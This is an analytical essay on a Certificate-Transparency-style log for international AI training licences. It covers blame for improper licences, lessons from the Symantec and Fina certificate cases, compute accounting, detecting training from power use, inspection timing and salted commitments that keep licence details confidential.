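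For licences, state C could sign a receipt containing the hash of L₆, the hash of the tree head and the time. P would collect receipts from several states before starting the run. If L₆ later proved improper, C could not claim that it had never received the licence. The receipt would not show that anyone in C had read L₆, or that C could have discovered the missing evaluation. The agreement would therefore have to define what a state must do after signing, such as request the evaluator's report within three days.

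### Convincing a third state

Suppose C accuses A's issuer of improper issuance. A blames the log's operator, the operator blames P, and state E, which trusts none of them, has to decide. It would need different evidence against each party:

| Party | Evidence that it was at fault |
|---|---|
| A's issuer | A's signature on L₆, and proof that D had not met the conditions |
| Log operator | A signed promise and a later, complete log without L₆; or two conflicting tree heads |
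| Provider P | P's signed notice that it accepted the job, without a valid inclusion proof or before the waiting period ended |

More than one of these may apply. Treitz and Künnemann distinguish parties that cause a failure together from parties that cause separate failures. If A signed L₆ improperly and the operator then hid it, E should hold each responsible for its own act, so A gains nothing by proving that the operator was dishonest.

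E can easily check A's signature against a list of issuers' keys that all fifteen states approved beforehand. The list should also record any agency to which A has delegated signing, as a public database does for the web's certificate authorities. In the researchers' tests, the blame for a false certificate falls on the authority that signed it if the main authority had registered that signer, and on the main authority otherwise. The states could apply the same rule, so that A would be blamed for a false licence signed by an office it had never registered.

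Proving that D had not met the conditions is harder, because it means proving that an evaluation didn't happen. The states could require every licence to include a hash of the evaluator's signed report. E would then ask A for the report. If A produced a matching report showing that a recognised evaluator had passed D, A would be cleared, and any remaining fault would lie with the evaluator or D. If the matching report showed that D had failed, A would be at fault. If A produced nothing, E could hold it responsible only if the agreement made failure to produce the report a breach in itself.

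Evidence about P has to exist before the run starts, because P could rewrite its own records afterwards. P would sign a notice naming the licence, the tree head and the planned start, and send it to the states that issue receipts. Their receipts would date the notice. If P had an inclusion proof with enough witnesses' signatures, had waited the seven days and had found no withdrawal, P would not be to blame. E would still need meter readings or an inspection to confirm that the run stayed within the licensed amount of computation.

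None of this obliges E to act. Treitz and Künnemann do not model punishment, and Hicks cites a finding that accountability weakened when English local authorities had to publish data instead of undergoing formal audits. The agreement would have to specify the penalty, such as suspending A's right to issue licences.

### When someone has stolen a key

The evidence against A's issuer shows that someone signed L₆ with A's key. In the Tamarin model, a party counts as corrupted once an attacker obtains its key, and Kong and colleagues make the same assumption for CTng. Theft and capture therefore lead to the same verdict. This is reasonable for deciding whether to trust the key, but E can't tell from it whether A's staff broke the rules or had the key stolen from them.

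A dishonest issuer could exploit this by claiming that its key had been stolen whenever it was caught. The log allows a stricter rule, under which A would have, say, three days to check the log for licences in its own name and disown any it didn't recognise. If A disowned L₆ on the second day, P would refuse the job and A would replace its key. If A said nothing until C objected on the sixth day, E could hold A responsible for its silence, whoever had used the key.

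The log would also limit the damage from a real theft. A thief can put a false date on a licence but can't add it to the part of the log covered by a tree head that other states already hold. Licences logged before the theft would remain reliable, so the states wouldn't have to reject everything A had signed, whereas browser makers rejected all of DigiNotar's certificates. This works only if the states know when the theft happened, and A may not know or may have a reason to name a later date.

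Someone who steals the log operator's key can frame the operator by signing a promise to log a licence that nobody submitted, waiting until the deadline has passed, and presenting the promise as proof of omission. Every signature in the evidence would be valid. If providers accept only inclusion proofs backed by witnesses, the states don't need promises, and a forged one would not prove an omission.

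## Who would notice a bad licence?

Signatures, receipts and tree heads can show who was at fault, but only after somebody has become suspicious. On the web, that is usually the owner of the website named in a false certificate, but training licences have nobody in an equivalent position.

A website owner is well placed to notice a false certificate. Google, for example, knows which certificates it has requested for google.com, so it can recognise one it didn't request without knowing how the certificate authority works. It also has a strong motive to look, because an impostor could use a false certificate against Google's users. Developer D also knows that L₆, its licence from state A's issuer, is improper, but D wants the licence and will not report it. The people whom a dangerous training run might harm have good reason to complain, but they can't tell from L₆ that D never passed the required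 evaluation.

Monitoring licences therefore differs from monitoring certificates. A web monitor looks for a name and asks its owner whether the certificate is genuine, but a licence monitor has to decide whether A was entitled to sign, which usually means checking the licence against facts outside the log.

### Symantec's test certificates

In the best-known success of Certificate Transparency (CT), a domain owner found a precertificate improperly issued for its own name. On 14 September 2015, a certificate authority belonging to Symantec issued a precertificate for google.com that Google had neither requested nor authorised. Google found it in the logs and published the discovery four days later (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015, *Improved Digital Certificate Security*). The precertificate was for an Extended Validation certificate, the only type for which Chrome then required logging.

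Symantec investigated and admitted issuing 23 test certificates, covering five organisations, without the owners' knowledge. Sleevi (2015) reports in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* that Google's engineers then found several more questionable certificates in a few minutes, using only the logs. Symantec looked again and on 12 October announced another 164. It also found 2,458 certificates for domains nobody had ever registered.

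Those 2,458 certificates are the closest web equivalent of an improper training licence. An unregistered domain has no owner, so nobody was watching for certificates in its name. Symantec had to audit its own records to count them, and it did so only because Google had complained about other certificates.

Mozilla's record of the case, *CA/Symantec Issues*, dates the practice to 2009. Some of Symantec's testing staff could request certificates that nobody then reviewed. Symantec dismissed three employees, and Chrome began requiring all new Symantec certificates to be logged, but more trouble emerged in January 2017. CrossCert, a Korean company that Symantec allowed to approve certificates on its behalf, had mishandled at least 127 certificates. Its employees had sometimes overridden warnings in Symantec's software, and Symantec had no procedure for reviewing the overrides. Symantec relied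 on outside audits to supervise CrossCert but had not noticed that CrossCert had narrowed its audit to save money. Browser makers then agreed to stop trusting Symantec's certificates in stages, and Mozilla scheduled the last stage for October 2018.

For some certificates, CrossCert's records of its telephone checks were so incomplete that nobody could tell afterwards whether it had made them properly. A state that questioned a careless licence could have the same problem. The log would prove that A had issued the licence, but the evidence of what A had checked beforehand would be in A's own files.

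### Eighteen months in plain sight

Even an owner with a strong reason to check the logs may not do so. Cloudflare runs a public service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 that computers use to look up websites' addresses. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina CA issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Fina logged them, so anyone could have found them, but the first public report appeared on 1 September 2025, 561 days after Fina issued the first one. By then Fina had revoked nine of them for its own reasons, and the other three were still in force.

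Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains frankly why the company missed the certificates. Cloudflare runs CT logs and sells a monitoring service, but its alerts didn't cover certificates for numerical addresses. It also received too many alerts about its own domains for staff to review by hand, hadn't set up adequate filters, and had left alerts off for some domains because of the noise. After outsiders noticed the certificates, Cloudflare's staff misrouted two private reports before the right team saw a message on a public mailing list.

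Almost all of the delay came before Cloudflare's team read the message at 10:59 on 3 September. Within 80 minutes of reading it, the team notified Fina and Microsoft, whose software trusted Fina's certificates. Microsoft was blocking the certificates by that evening, and Fina had revoked the last of them by 06:34 the next morning.

Fina said it had made the certificates for internal testing and had entered the address by mistake. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused them. Even without a complaint from Cloudflare, the certificates should have aroused suspicion, because they named a fictitious company, TEST D.D., and mostly unregistered domains. They also appeared to break industry rules cited in the public *Incident Report*. A program that checked every new certificate for such signs could have flagged the first one in February 2024.

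### Can monitors miss entries?

Few website owners read the logs themselves. Most rely on search services, which copy the logs and look up certificates by name. In *Certificate Transparency in the Wild*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2019) tested five of these services and estimated that an owner without one would have to download about 28 gigabytes of new entries every day.

The researchers had no complete list of certificates, so they combined the results from all five services and counted what each had missed. For the 1,000 most popular websites, the services missed between 12.6 and 52.3 per cent of the certificates. They missed a much smaller share for less popular websites. The researchers also tested the services with 102 new certificates of their own. Four services showed all of them within eight hours, but the fifth took weeks.

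Andrew Ayer disputes these figures, including the claim that his service, SSLMate, missed 47.1 per cent. Kimura (2023) asked the CT community in *Reliability of Monitors* whether anyone had a remedy, and Ayer replied that the researchers had read only the first of several pages of results. He said they had also counted precertificates as missing when SSLMate had deliberately returned the matching final certificates instead, and that they could not name one valid certificate it had really missed. Ayer has a commercial interest in the question, but his objections are specific, and the high figure for SSLMate is hard to rely on.

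In *Certificate Transparency Revisited*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024) proposed "watchers", programs that send the same query to several monitors and investigate any differences. A 52-day trial found 14 possible flaws in six monitors. One service treated capital and small letters as different, so an attacker could have hidden a certificate for facebook.com by capitalising some of the letters. This is better evidence than a count of missing results, because others can check each flaw. But some of the team also worked on the 2019 study, and the trial took place in early 2020. The number of new log entries to monitor rose from about 6 million a day in 2018 to about 15 million in 2022, and Google has suspended its search service since the trial.

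For licences, missing entries would hardly matter, because a state with access to the log could read all 200 itself. States are more likely to repeat Cloudflare's mistakes. A state might not check some types of licence, or might get so many trivial alerts that it ignores the important ones. It might also have no clear place for outsiders to send a warning. The fifteen states should therefore require named officials to read each new licence by a deadline. If all fifteen may read the log but none has to, each can assume that another has done it.

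### Who could recognise each kind of bad licence

A **forged licence** is the easiest to recognise, because A's issuer is in the same position as a website owner. It knows which licences it has signed and doesn't want a thief using its key. Each issuer has on average 13 licences in the log, so an official could compare them with the issuer's own files in minutes. The files need to be on a separate system from the signing key, perhaps on paper, or the thief could add a false record to match the forged licence. A might still keep quiet out of embarrassment, as DigiNotar did in 2011. The rule that A must disown an unfamiliar licence within three days or be held responsible for it would discourage this.

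An **overreaching licence** can be recognised by a program, which any state could run. For each new entry, the program would check whether:

- the agreement allows A to license a run of this size
- the date on the licence fits its position in the log
- the named data centre is on the states' list and has enough chips
- a recognised evaluator is named
- D's other licences, added to this one, would exceed a limit.

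The last check would catch a developer that split one large run into several smaller ones.

Such a program can also compare a licence's terms with each other. Suppose a licence allows 10²⁵ operations and reserves 10,000 chips for 90 days. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is a reasonable assumption for the widely used H100 chip, the reserved chips could perform

10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵

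operations, three times the permitted amount. There may be an innocent explanation, such as time set aside for failed attempts, but it gives another state a precise question to ask. L₆ would pass all these checks if A had filled it in carefully.

To recognise a **careless licence**, somebody has to read the evidence behind it. The agreement could assign each licence to three other states, which A must not be able to choose, and give their experts the evaluator's report. If the issuers signed 100 licences a year, each state would have about 20 reviews to do. Reviewers would easily spot a missing report, a summary written by the developer, or a report about a different model. Spotting these problems would be harder if D had the right to keep parts of the file secret.

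Peer reviewers would be less likely to spot a weak evaluation. In March 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards advanced AI as an extreme danger, published an informal account of its work on verification. MIRI's *Summary* describes the science of evaluations as still in its early stages and says that AI capabilities are outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. It is also hard to be sure that the developer gave the evaluator the right model. A training licence raises a further problem because the model doesn't exist yet, so the evidence can concern only an earlier model, the developer's precautions, or a forecast of the new model's capabilities. Competent reviewers could disagree about all of these, so peer review would catch neglect much more reliably than poor judgement.

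A **covert licence** is the hardest to recognise, because its issuer knows it is improper and can prepare for questions. If the licence has no evaluator's report, as with L₆, a reviewer need only ask for one. A more careful issuer would attach a forged report, which the evaluator could expose by searching the log for licences that cite its work and comparing them with the reports it has signed. Evaluators would come closest to being the missing complainant, because they know what they have certified and a forgery in their name damages their reputation.

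If A also controls the evaluator, the paperwork may be perfect. The other states would then need a second evaluation, an inspection of D's work, or an insider willing to talk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, describes whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as relatively simple to set up. How well these work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. A covert licence may involve only a few officials, but hundreds of people at D and the provider might see some part of the training run.

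### Runs that never reach the log

All of these people can notice a bad licence only if it is logged. If A signs L₆ without logging it, and provider P is part of the plan and runs the job anyway, the other states will find nothing in the log to question. The Fina certificates could have gone undetected in the same way. Most programs that use Cloudflare's address service don't require certificates to be logged, and Cloudflare calls the discovery lucky because it depended on Fina having logged its certificates.

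Improving the log cannot close this gap. The states would have to find out what the chips were running and match every large training run to a licence.

The simplest cross-check is to make every provider report its large jobs each month, with the dates, the number of chips and each licence's position in the log. This would expose a provider that had forgotten to check a licence. A complicit provider would leave D's run out of its report, so the states would also need to check that the reported jobs account for all of the provider's chip time.

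*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, inspectors verify the entries, and the operator then shows that too little chip time is left over for a forbidden run. If P has 20,000 chips, it has 1.8 million chip-days in a 90-day period. At the speed assumed above, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 290,000 chip-days, or 16 per cent of the total. P would therefore have to account for more than 84 per cent of its chip time to rule out one hidden run of this size, and more than 98 per cent to rule out one of 10²⁴ operations.

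P could falsify the register by recording D's run as ordinary work for another customer. Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors rerun a sample of the declared jobs and check that the results match. Developers would have to hand over code and data, so the inspectors would need a data centre that all sides trusted to keep the code and data secret. Baker and colleagues would also use power meters to estimate the total amount of computation without relying on P's figures. They list the modelling needed to estimate computation from electricity use as an unsolved research problem.

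#### Finding the chips

Compute accounting works only if the states know how many chips P has. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty with supporting analysis, would get this count from the sales records of chip makers and distributors. National authorities would compare the complete records with the clusters operators declared, and international inspectors could check samples.

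Few companies make the most advanced chips or their essential parts, so tracking new chips is feasible, but older ones are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but only 15 per cent to specific buildings. Epoch was cataloguing large data centres from public sources, so governments with access to sales records should do better. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten think that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

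Satellites can help find large sites, mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten consider them reliable for sites above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. D's run might use only about 4 megawatts, because completing 10²⁵ operations in 90 days would take about 3,200 H100s, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s use about 130 megawatts. A run ten times as large would use about 42 megawatts and be much harder to hide in an unknown building. D could also spread the work over several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training may let groups of around 5,000 chips carry out a large run together.

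P's data centre is probably not secret. A satellite can show that it exists and roughly how large it is, but not whether its chips are training a model for D or running one for ordinary customers.

#### Recognising training from its power use

Training may be recognisable from the electricity that chips use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo, 2026) measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip ten million times a second. The chip ran seventeen language models and twenty-five programs unrelated to AI, producing 930 five-second recordings. A classifier distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was the chip updating the model at the end of each step.

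This result is promising, but it comes from one chip in a laboratory. P's inspectors would face thousands of chips and an operator trying to deceive them. Gargiulo also recorded 680 examples in which the operator used one of four methods to disguise training as ordinary use, but describes these methods as a starting point, not a full test. False alarms are also a concern, because a classifier that was wrong about 3 per cent of innocent jobs would produce 30 false accusations of secret training for every 1,000 such jobs.

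*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026) tries to detect training from outside the chips, using the power draw of a whole data centre. Training repeats the same step, which produces a regular pulse in the power draw. The detector tracks this pulse as its frequency drifts and smaller jobs run in the background. The paper also estimates what an operator would have to pay to hide the pulse. The test data are synthetic because no real recordings were available, so the method's performance in a working data centre is still unknown.

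#### What states could use now

Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually have six largely independent ways to verify compliance. Three use features of the chips or devices attached to them, and three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence services. They expect that determined states could get around the technical methods until much more research is done. Scher and Thiergart likewise say that most of the methods they reviewed need years of development, but that physical access can often take their place. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately if states let them in.

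Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about data centres that states already monitor. They expect permanent inspectors, cameras, meters and repeated jobs to be enough, since inspectors could cut the power if doubts remained. But they consider only technical feasibility, not legal or commercial objections. For a log of training licences, those objections could prevent inspections altogether, because state B may refuse to let foreign inspectors into P's building. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect that finding hidden chips will become intractable as dangerous runs need less computation.

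The chips could also check the licence themselves, so that P's cooperation would no longer be enough. Several of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include chips that stop working without a valid digital permit. A chip could in principle also require an inclusion proof. However, Scher and Thiergart doubt that the security of current chips would withstand a well-resourced state, and existing chips would need to be modified or replaced.

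For now, the states would have to rely mainly on inspections and informants to find an unlogged run. The technical methods could help them choose which data centres to visit.

### Could the states stop D in time?

Noticing L₆ helps only if it happens early enough. The times below are assumptions, because no existing licensing body could serve as a guide to working speed. D plans a 90-day run, and the seven-day waiting period applies.

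| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | A submits L₆ to the log |
| 1 | The other states have compared tree heads and countersigned. Their programs check L₆ and find nothing wrong |
| 4 | State C, one of the reviewers, has read L₆ and asks A for the evaluator's report |
| 8 | The waiting period ends and D's run starts |
| 11 | A's deadline to answer passes without a valid report |
| 18 | The reviewers finish their assessment |
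| 21 | The states vote to withdraw L₆ |
| 22 | P sees the withdrawal and stops the run |

D has trained for 14 days by then, or 16 per cent of the run. Logging takes only one day of the 22. Most of the rest is spent waiting for A's answer, assessing it and reaching a decision, and faster proofs would not shorten those steps.

The result gets worse quickly if the states are slower:

| When P stops the run | Share of the run completed |
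|---|---|
| Before day 8 | None |
| Day 22, as above | 16% |
| Day 36, if A obtains two more weeks to answer | 31% |
| Day 49, about as long as DigiNotar's Google certificate went unnoticed | 46% |
| Day 98 or later | All of it |

If the states learned about L₆ as quickly as Google announced Symantec's precertificate, they would know before the run began. If they took as long as it took for anyone to report Fina's first certificate, they would find out more than a year after D had finished.

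D can also shorten the run by using more chips. A run of 10²⁵ operations would take 90 days on about 3,200 chips, but only nine days on 32,000 if D used them equally efficiently. D would then finish on day 17, before the reviewers had completed their assessment. A waiting period chosen for a 90-day run would be too short for this one.

The best remedy is to let an objection delay the start. If C's request on day 4 obliged P to wait until the states had decided, D would complete none of its run, however many chips it had. C could abuse this power to delay a competitor. To limit that, the agreement might require two of the three reviewing states to object, and let the hold expire on day 22 unless the states had voted to withdraw the licence. An honest developer would then lose at most two weeks. Extending the waiting period to 22 days for everyone would give the same protection without letting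 any state single out a developer, but it would delay every proper run.

Stopping a run halfway is a poor substitute because developers save copies of a model as it trains. D would still have a partly trained model on day 22 and could continue training it elsewhere. P would have to keep D from removing the saved copies, and the agreement would have to say who then controls them.

For an unlogged run, the timetable depends on inspections. Suppose inspectors arrive at each data centre at random times, on average once every T days, and a visit has a probability q of exposing a hidden run. The chance of catching D within 90 days is

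1 − e^(−90q/T)

| Average time between visits | Every visit exposes the run | Half of visits expose it |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 63% | 39% |
| 30 days | 95% | 78% |

Visiting each of 30 providers monthly would take about 365 inspections a year. Even if every visit were successful, the average wait for the first would be 30 days, and D would have completed a third of its run by then. If D used 32,000 chips and finished in nine days, the chance of catching it before it finished would fall from 95 to 26 per cent.

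## What would the log reveal, and can that be limited?

State C can't question L₆, developer D's improper licence, without reading it, and anyone who reads L₆ learns who is about to train a large model, where, and on what scale. C may have a leading developer of its own that would like this information. States will accept the log only if they can tolerate what it reveals to others.

### What each field gives away

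| Field in the licence | What a reader learns | Who could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | D is about to start a large run | Competitors, investors |
| Provider and site | Who P's customer is, and where the model will be stored | Rival providers, spies, military planners |
| Ceiling on computation | Roughly what the run costs and how capable the model may be | Competitors, investors |
| Dates | When a finished model will exist | Competitors planning a release, spies planning a theft |
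| Evaluation results | What D's earlier models can do and where their safeguards fail | Competitors, attackers |
| Security conditions | How P protects the model | Spies, criminals |

Readers can also combine fields. A ceiling of 10²⁵ operations means about 6.9 million chip-hours at the speed assumed earlier, or $14 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. If the run lasts 90 days, it needs about 3,200 chips. A competitor would then know D's budget and the size of its order with P. An official who saw the entry before it was published could use it to trade P's shares.

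Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, considers what companies should disclose before they train a model. Sixteen companies had promised in 2024 to be open about how they assess risks, except where publication would increase risk or do commercial harm out of proportion to its benefit. They would share those details only with trusted parties such as their home governments. Belfield lists eight kinds of information that this could cover:

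- the expected dates of the run
- the amount of computation
- the training data
- the expected capabilities and risks
- the plan for monitoring the model during training
- the location, ownership, power source and size of the computing cluster
- security measures
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long.

He makes a good case for publishing much of this. Evaluators could reserve staff for the date when training ends, and public services could prepare for the new model. Readers could also check a company's figures against each other, because the duration, computation and amount of data should roughly fit the capabilities it predicts. The company already has all this information, so sharing it would take little effort. A public log would also let evaluators and D's own staff look for false claims. An evaluator can't discover that A has forged one of its reports unless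 it can read the licence that cites the report.

The case for secrecy is strongest for security measures. Belfield would tell the public only whether they are adequate and give the details to trusted governments. He is less worried about revealing location, because a cluster that draws a gigawatt is economical only for frontier training and satellites can see its power supply. This argument doesn't apply to D's run, which would use about 4 megawatts and could go unnoticed among P's other work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that many safety details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. It proposes giving auditors deep access and publishing only a summary or redacted report. If each licence carries a hash of the evaluator's report, as suggested earlier, the report itself can stay out of the log.

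Companies can also use confidentiality as an excuse. Hicks notes that they rarely disclose anything they can call commercially sensitive unless forced to, and that Uber cited privacy when its drivers asked for information about the system that managed them. The agreement should therefore specify which fields are secret instead of letting D choose.

A further problem with a licence log is that its readers include foreign governments. D may trust its home government with its plans, but not a state that owns one of its competitors.

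### What the web's logs exposed

Website owners have had a similar problem with CT. A certificate lists the names it protects, and these can include test servers and staff login pages that the owner never advertised. *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (2018) tested how quickly strangers notice such names. The researchers made up eleven random names and revealed them only by obtaining logged certificates. The first lookups came between 73 seconds and about three minutes after logging. One machine that later connected to the researchers' computers probed 30 ports (numbered entry points), probably with hostile intent.

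*When Certificate Transparency Is Too Transparent* (Roberts and Levin, 2019) found that the logs have also exposed business secrets. Microsoft's certificates for a cloud security service revealed the names of more than 4,000 customers. The media company Discovery obtained a certificate with "samsungtv" in its name eight months before it released an app for Samsung televisions. When a website obtained a separate certificate for each user, anyone could chart its growth from the issue dates. A licence log could expose P's customers and D's plans in the same way, and nobody could delete the entries afterwards.

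Certificate authorities proposed redaction, which means logging a certificate with part of the name hidden. Symantec had already run a special log, Deneb, for this purpose. A draft standard by Stradling and Messeri, published in January 2017, described three methods:

- The owner could use a wildcard certificate. One for *.example.com covers topsecret.example.com without naming it.
- The owner could have a subordinate authority that can issue certificates only for the owner's names. The log would record that authority's certificate instead of each one it issued.
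- The authority could replace the private part of the name with a hash.

Chrome's developers worried that redaction would also hide false certificates. In *Policy Discussion*, Sleevi (2016) gave the example of an entry for `*.?.com`, from which monitors would learn nothing useful. One option he suggested would have allowed redaction only of the part before a name like secret.example.com. Mozilla's *CA/CT Redaction* lists further objections. An owner who found an unfamiliar redacted entry would have to ask the authority what was redacted, and it might be unable or unwilling to answer. If whoever had requested the certificate could veto disclosure, attackers could keep their own certificates hidden. Redaction also leaves the number of certificates visible, and anyone who finds the full certificate can log it.

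In May 2016 Chrome's developers announced that redacted entries would not meet Chrome's logging rules for the time being (*Name Redaction*, 2016). Symantec offered redaction anyway. Ayer's *Why Chrome 53 is Rejecting Chase Bank's Symantec Certificate* describes how Chase and United Airlines chose it for public websites, whose names weren't secret. United replaced its certificates in time, but visitors to one of Chase's sites got a security warning. The standards group removed redaction from version 2.0, and Stradling and Messeri's separate draft expired in July 2017. Several certificate authorities tried to revive the idea that November, but browsers never adopted it.

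Owners who want to hide a name now mostly use wildcards or a private certificate authority. Browsers don't require logging for a private authority, because only computers that have its key installed will trust it. Other owners switch off the logging requirement on their company's computers or accept that the name will be public.

The veto problem would be the most serious for licences. If D or A's issuer could refuse to open a hidden entry, L₆ would stay hidden, so the right to open entries must belong to states that neither of them controls. Chase's mistake suggests that developers would also hide more than they need to if they could choose what to hide. The equivalent of a wildcard would be a licence valid at any data centre in state B. It would hide P's name, but other states could no longer check whether the site had enough chips for the run.

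### Five ways to log D's licence

The fifteen states have at least five options:

1. **Full publication.** Anyone can read L₆ in the log.
2. **Treaty parties only.** The fifteen governments can read it.
3. **Commitments opened to inspectors.** The log shows only a commitment, which is a salted hash that fixes the licence's contents without revealing them. A must open it to experts from the three reviewing states.
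4. **Delayed publication.** The log shows a commitment now and the full licence a year after the run ends.
5. **Proofs about a hidden licence.** The log shows a commitment and a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces readers that the licence follows a rule but tells them nothing else about it.

The table shows who can read each field, apart from A, D and P, who know the contents anyway.

| Field | Full publication | Treaty parties only | Commitment opened to inspectors | Delayed publication | Proof about a hidden licence |
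|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Everyone | Fifteen states | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone |
| Developer | Everyone | Fifteen states | Inspectors | Everyone, later | Nobody |
| Provider and site | Everyone | Fifteen states | Inspectors | Everyone, later | Nobody, but the site is on the approved list |
| Ceiling | Everyone | Fifteen states | Inspectors | Everyone, later | Nobody, but it is within A's limit |
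| Dates | Everyone | Fifteen states | Inspectors | Everyone, later | Nobody, but they fit the time of entry |
| Evaluation result | Everyone | Fifteen states | Inspectors | Everyone, later | Nobody, but a recognised evaluator signed a pass |

Each option leaves monitors able to catch different kinds of improper issuance:

| Option | Forged | Overreaching | Careless | Covert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
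| Full publication | Yes, by A | Yes, by anyone | Yes, by reviewers who see the report | Sometimes, by reviewers, evaluators or insiders |
| Treaty parties only | Yes, by A | Yes, by any state | Yes, by reviewers who see the report | Sometimes, but evaluators and insiders can't search the log |
| Commitment opened to inspectors | Yes, by A | Yes, by inspectors | Yes, by inspectors who see the report | Sometimes, by inspectors |
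| Delayed publication | Yes, by A | Only after the run | Only after the run | Sometimes, after the run |
| Proof about a hidden licence | Yes, by A | Yes, if the proof covers the rule | Only if the report is missing or unsigned | Only if A can't get a signed report |

A can spot a forged licence under every option by comparing the commitments in its name with its files. In *Certificate Transparency with Privacy*, Eskandarian, Messeri and colleagues (2017) suggest a similar check for websites, in which a monitor counts the hidden entries and compares the total with the number of hidden names the owner has registered. A's check wouldn't expose a covert licence, because A would have it on file.

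Letting fewer states read a licence reduces the risk of a leak but makes problems easier to miss. Suppose each reading state has a 5 per cent chance of leaking a given licence. The chance of a leak is about 54 per cent with fifteen readers and 14 per cent with three. But suppose the three reviewers are drawn at random from the fourteen states other than A, three of those fourteen are A's allies, and two reviewers must object to delay a run. There is about a 9 per cent chance (34/364) that at least two reviewers are allies. In that case L₆ would go through, and no other state could read it and complain.

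Software could also limit which records each reader sees. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) built a log of the data that leaves an AI service, in which each user can see only their own records. The log runs in a protected part of a processor that its operator can't look into, and users can check which software is running there. They must also check that the service writes to the same log they are reading, since the operator could otherwise keep two. A licence log built this way could show each state only the licences it had to review. But the states would have to trust the processor's maker, which is subject to some government's laws.

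Delayed publication would come too late to stop D's training run, but it would let outsiders find mistakes that governments had missed or ignored. It would also give officials a reason to be careful, as long as A can't prevent publication. A should therefore give the reviewers the full licence and salt at the start.

The best arrangement is probably to give each group different access. All fifteen states would immediately see the developer, site, ceiling and dates, which they need for the checks described earlier. At first, only the three reviewers would see the evaluator's report and the security details, and the public would see only a commitment. A year after the run, the public would see everything except the security details. D would still have to reveal its plans to states that support its competitors. But if those four fields were hidden from states, they could not notice an overreaching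 licence, and only the reviewers could question a covert one.

### Guessing what a hash hides

To hide L₆, the log could simply store the hash of its terms, H(L₆). But a reader who can guess the terms can test each guess. Suppose there are 40 possible developers, 30 providers, 20 usual ceilings, 365 starting dates and 12 usual lengths of run. That gives

40 × 30 × 20 × 365 × 12 ≈ 105 million

possible licences. A reader would hash each of them and compare the results with the log. Manger pointed out this weakness in the web's redaction proposal in 2016. Someone who wanted to uncover a hidden eight-digit customer number would need to try 100 million hashes, which would take only seconds.

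The remedy is to add a long random number, the salt, before hashing:

K₆ = H(s ‖ L₆)

The log stores K₆, and D gives P L₆ and the salt s. P hashes them together and checks that the result is K₆, then checks the inclusion proof for K₆. A reader without the salt would have to guess it along with the terms, which isn't feasible because the salt is 256 random bits. A can't later claim that K₆ stands for another licence, because that would require finding a different input with the same hash.

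If states want to open some fields but not others, A should commit to each field separately and give each its own salt. If the fields shared a salt, anyone who had seen one field opened could instantly test all 20 usual ceilings.

Stradling and Messeri left out the random salt so that a website's owner could check whether a hidden name matched one it knew. A doesn't need this ability, because it can keep the salts in its own files.

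A log needs salts even if only states may read it, because its proofs go to developers and providers. D's inclusion proof in the eight-entry log includes h₅, the hash of another developer's licence, L₅. If L₅ contained only guessable terms, D could work them out from h₅.

### When the time gives it away

Even a perfect commitment doesn't hide when A made the entry. Roberts and Levin warn that the web's logs would still reveal this timing if they hid names. Eskandarian and colleagues hide the times of the neighbouring entries in their zero-knowledge proof that a certificate is missing from a log. If those times were visible, an investigator who suspected that someone had visited a particular website could look up the site's certificate and check whether its time fell between them.

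The problem is worse for licences because so few are issued. If the fifteen issuers sign 100 licences a year between them, A signs one about every eight weeks. Suppose a competitor hears that D has applied to A, and a new entry from A appears the following week. The competitor can be fairly sure that D has its licence and that D may start training seven days later.

One remedy is batching, in which the operator adds new entries only at fixed times. A monthly batch would contain about eight licences, and D might have to wait a month for the next one. But if readers can see which issuer made each entry, there would still be about a 57 per cent chance that D's licence was the only one from A in its batch, assuming that licences arrive at random. Batching would therefore work well only if the log also hid the issuer's name from the public, but then outsiders couldn't tell which issuer to question.

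Dummy entries work better. If every issuer submitted exactly one entry a week, either a licence or a dummy, the log would receive 780 entries a year, about 100 of them real, and the time of an entry would reveal nothing. D would wait at most a week for A's next entry, or longer if A had several licences to submit.

But A could log L₆ and tell the other states that it was a dummy. The agreement would need these rules to prevent that:

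1. A must open every entry to the three reviewers, including the dummies. A dummy is a commitment to the word "dummy".
2. Each reviewer signs a receipt saying whether the entry is a licence or a dummy.
3. P needs all three receipts, and each must say that the entry is a licence.

A can't open the same commitment as a dummy for the reviewers and as L₆ for P. If A refuses to open the entry, P has no receipts and turns D away. Each state would have to review about three entries a week, most of them dummies that take seconds to check. If reviewers opened only one entry in ten to save time, A would have a 90 per cent chance of hiding L₆.

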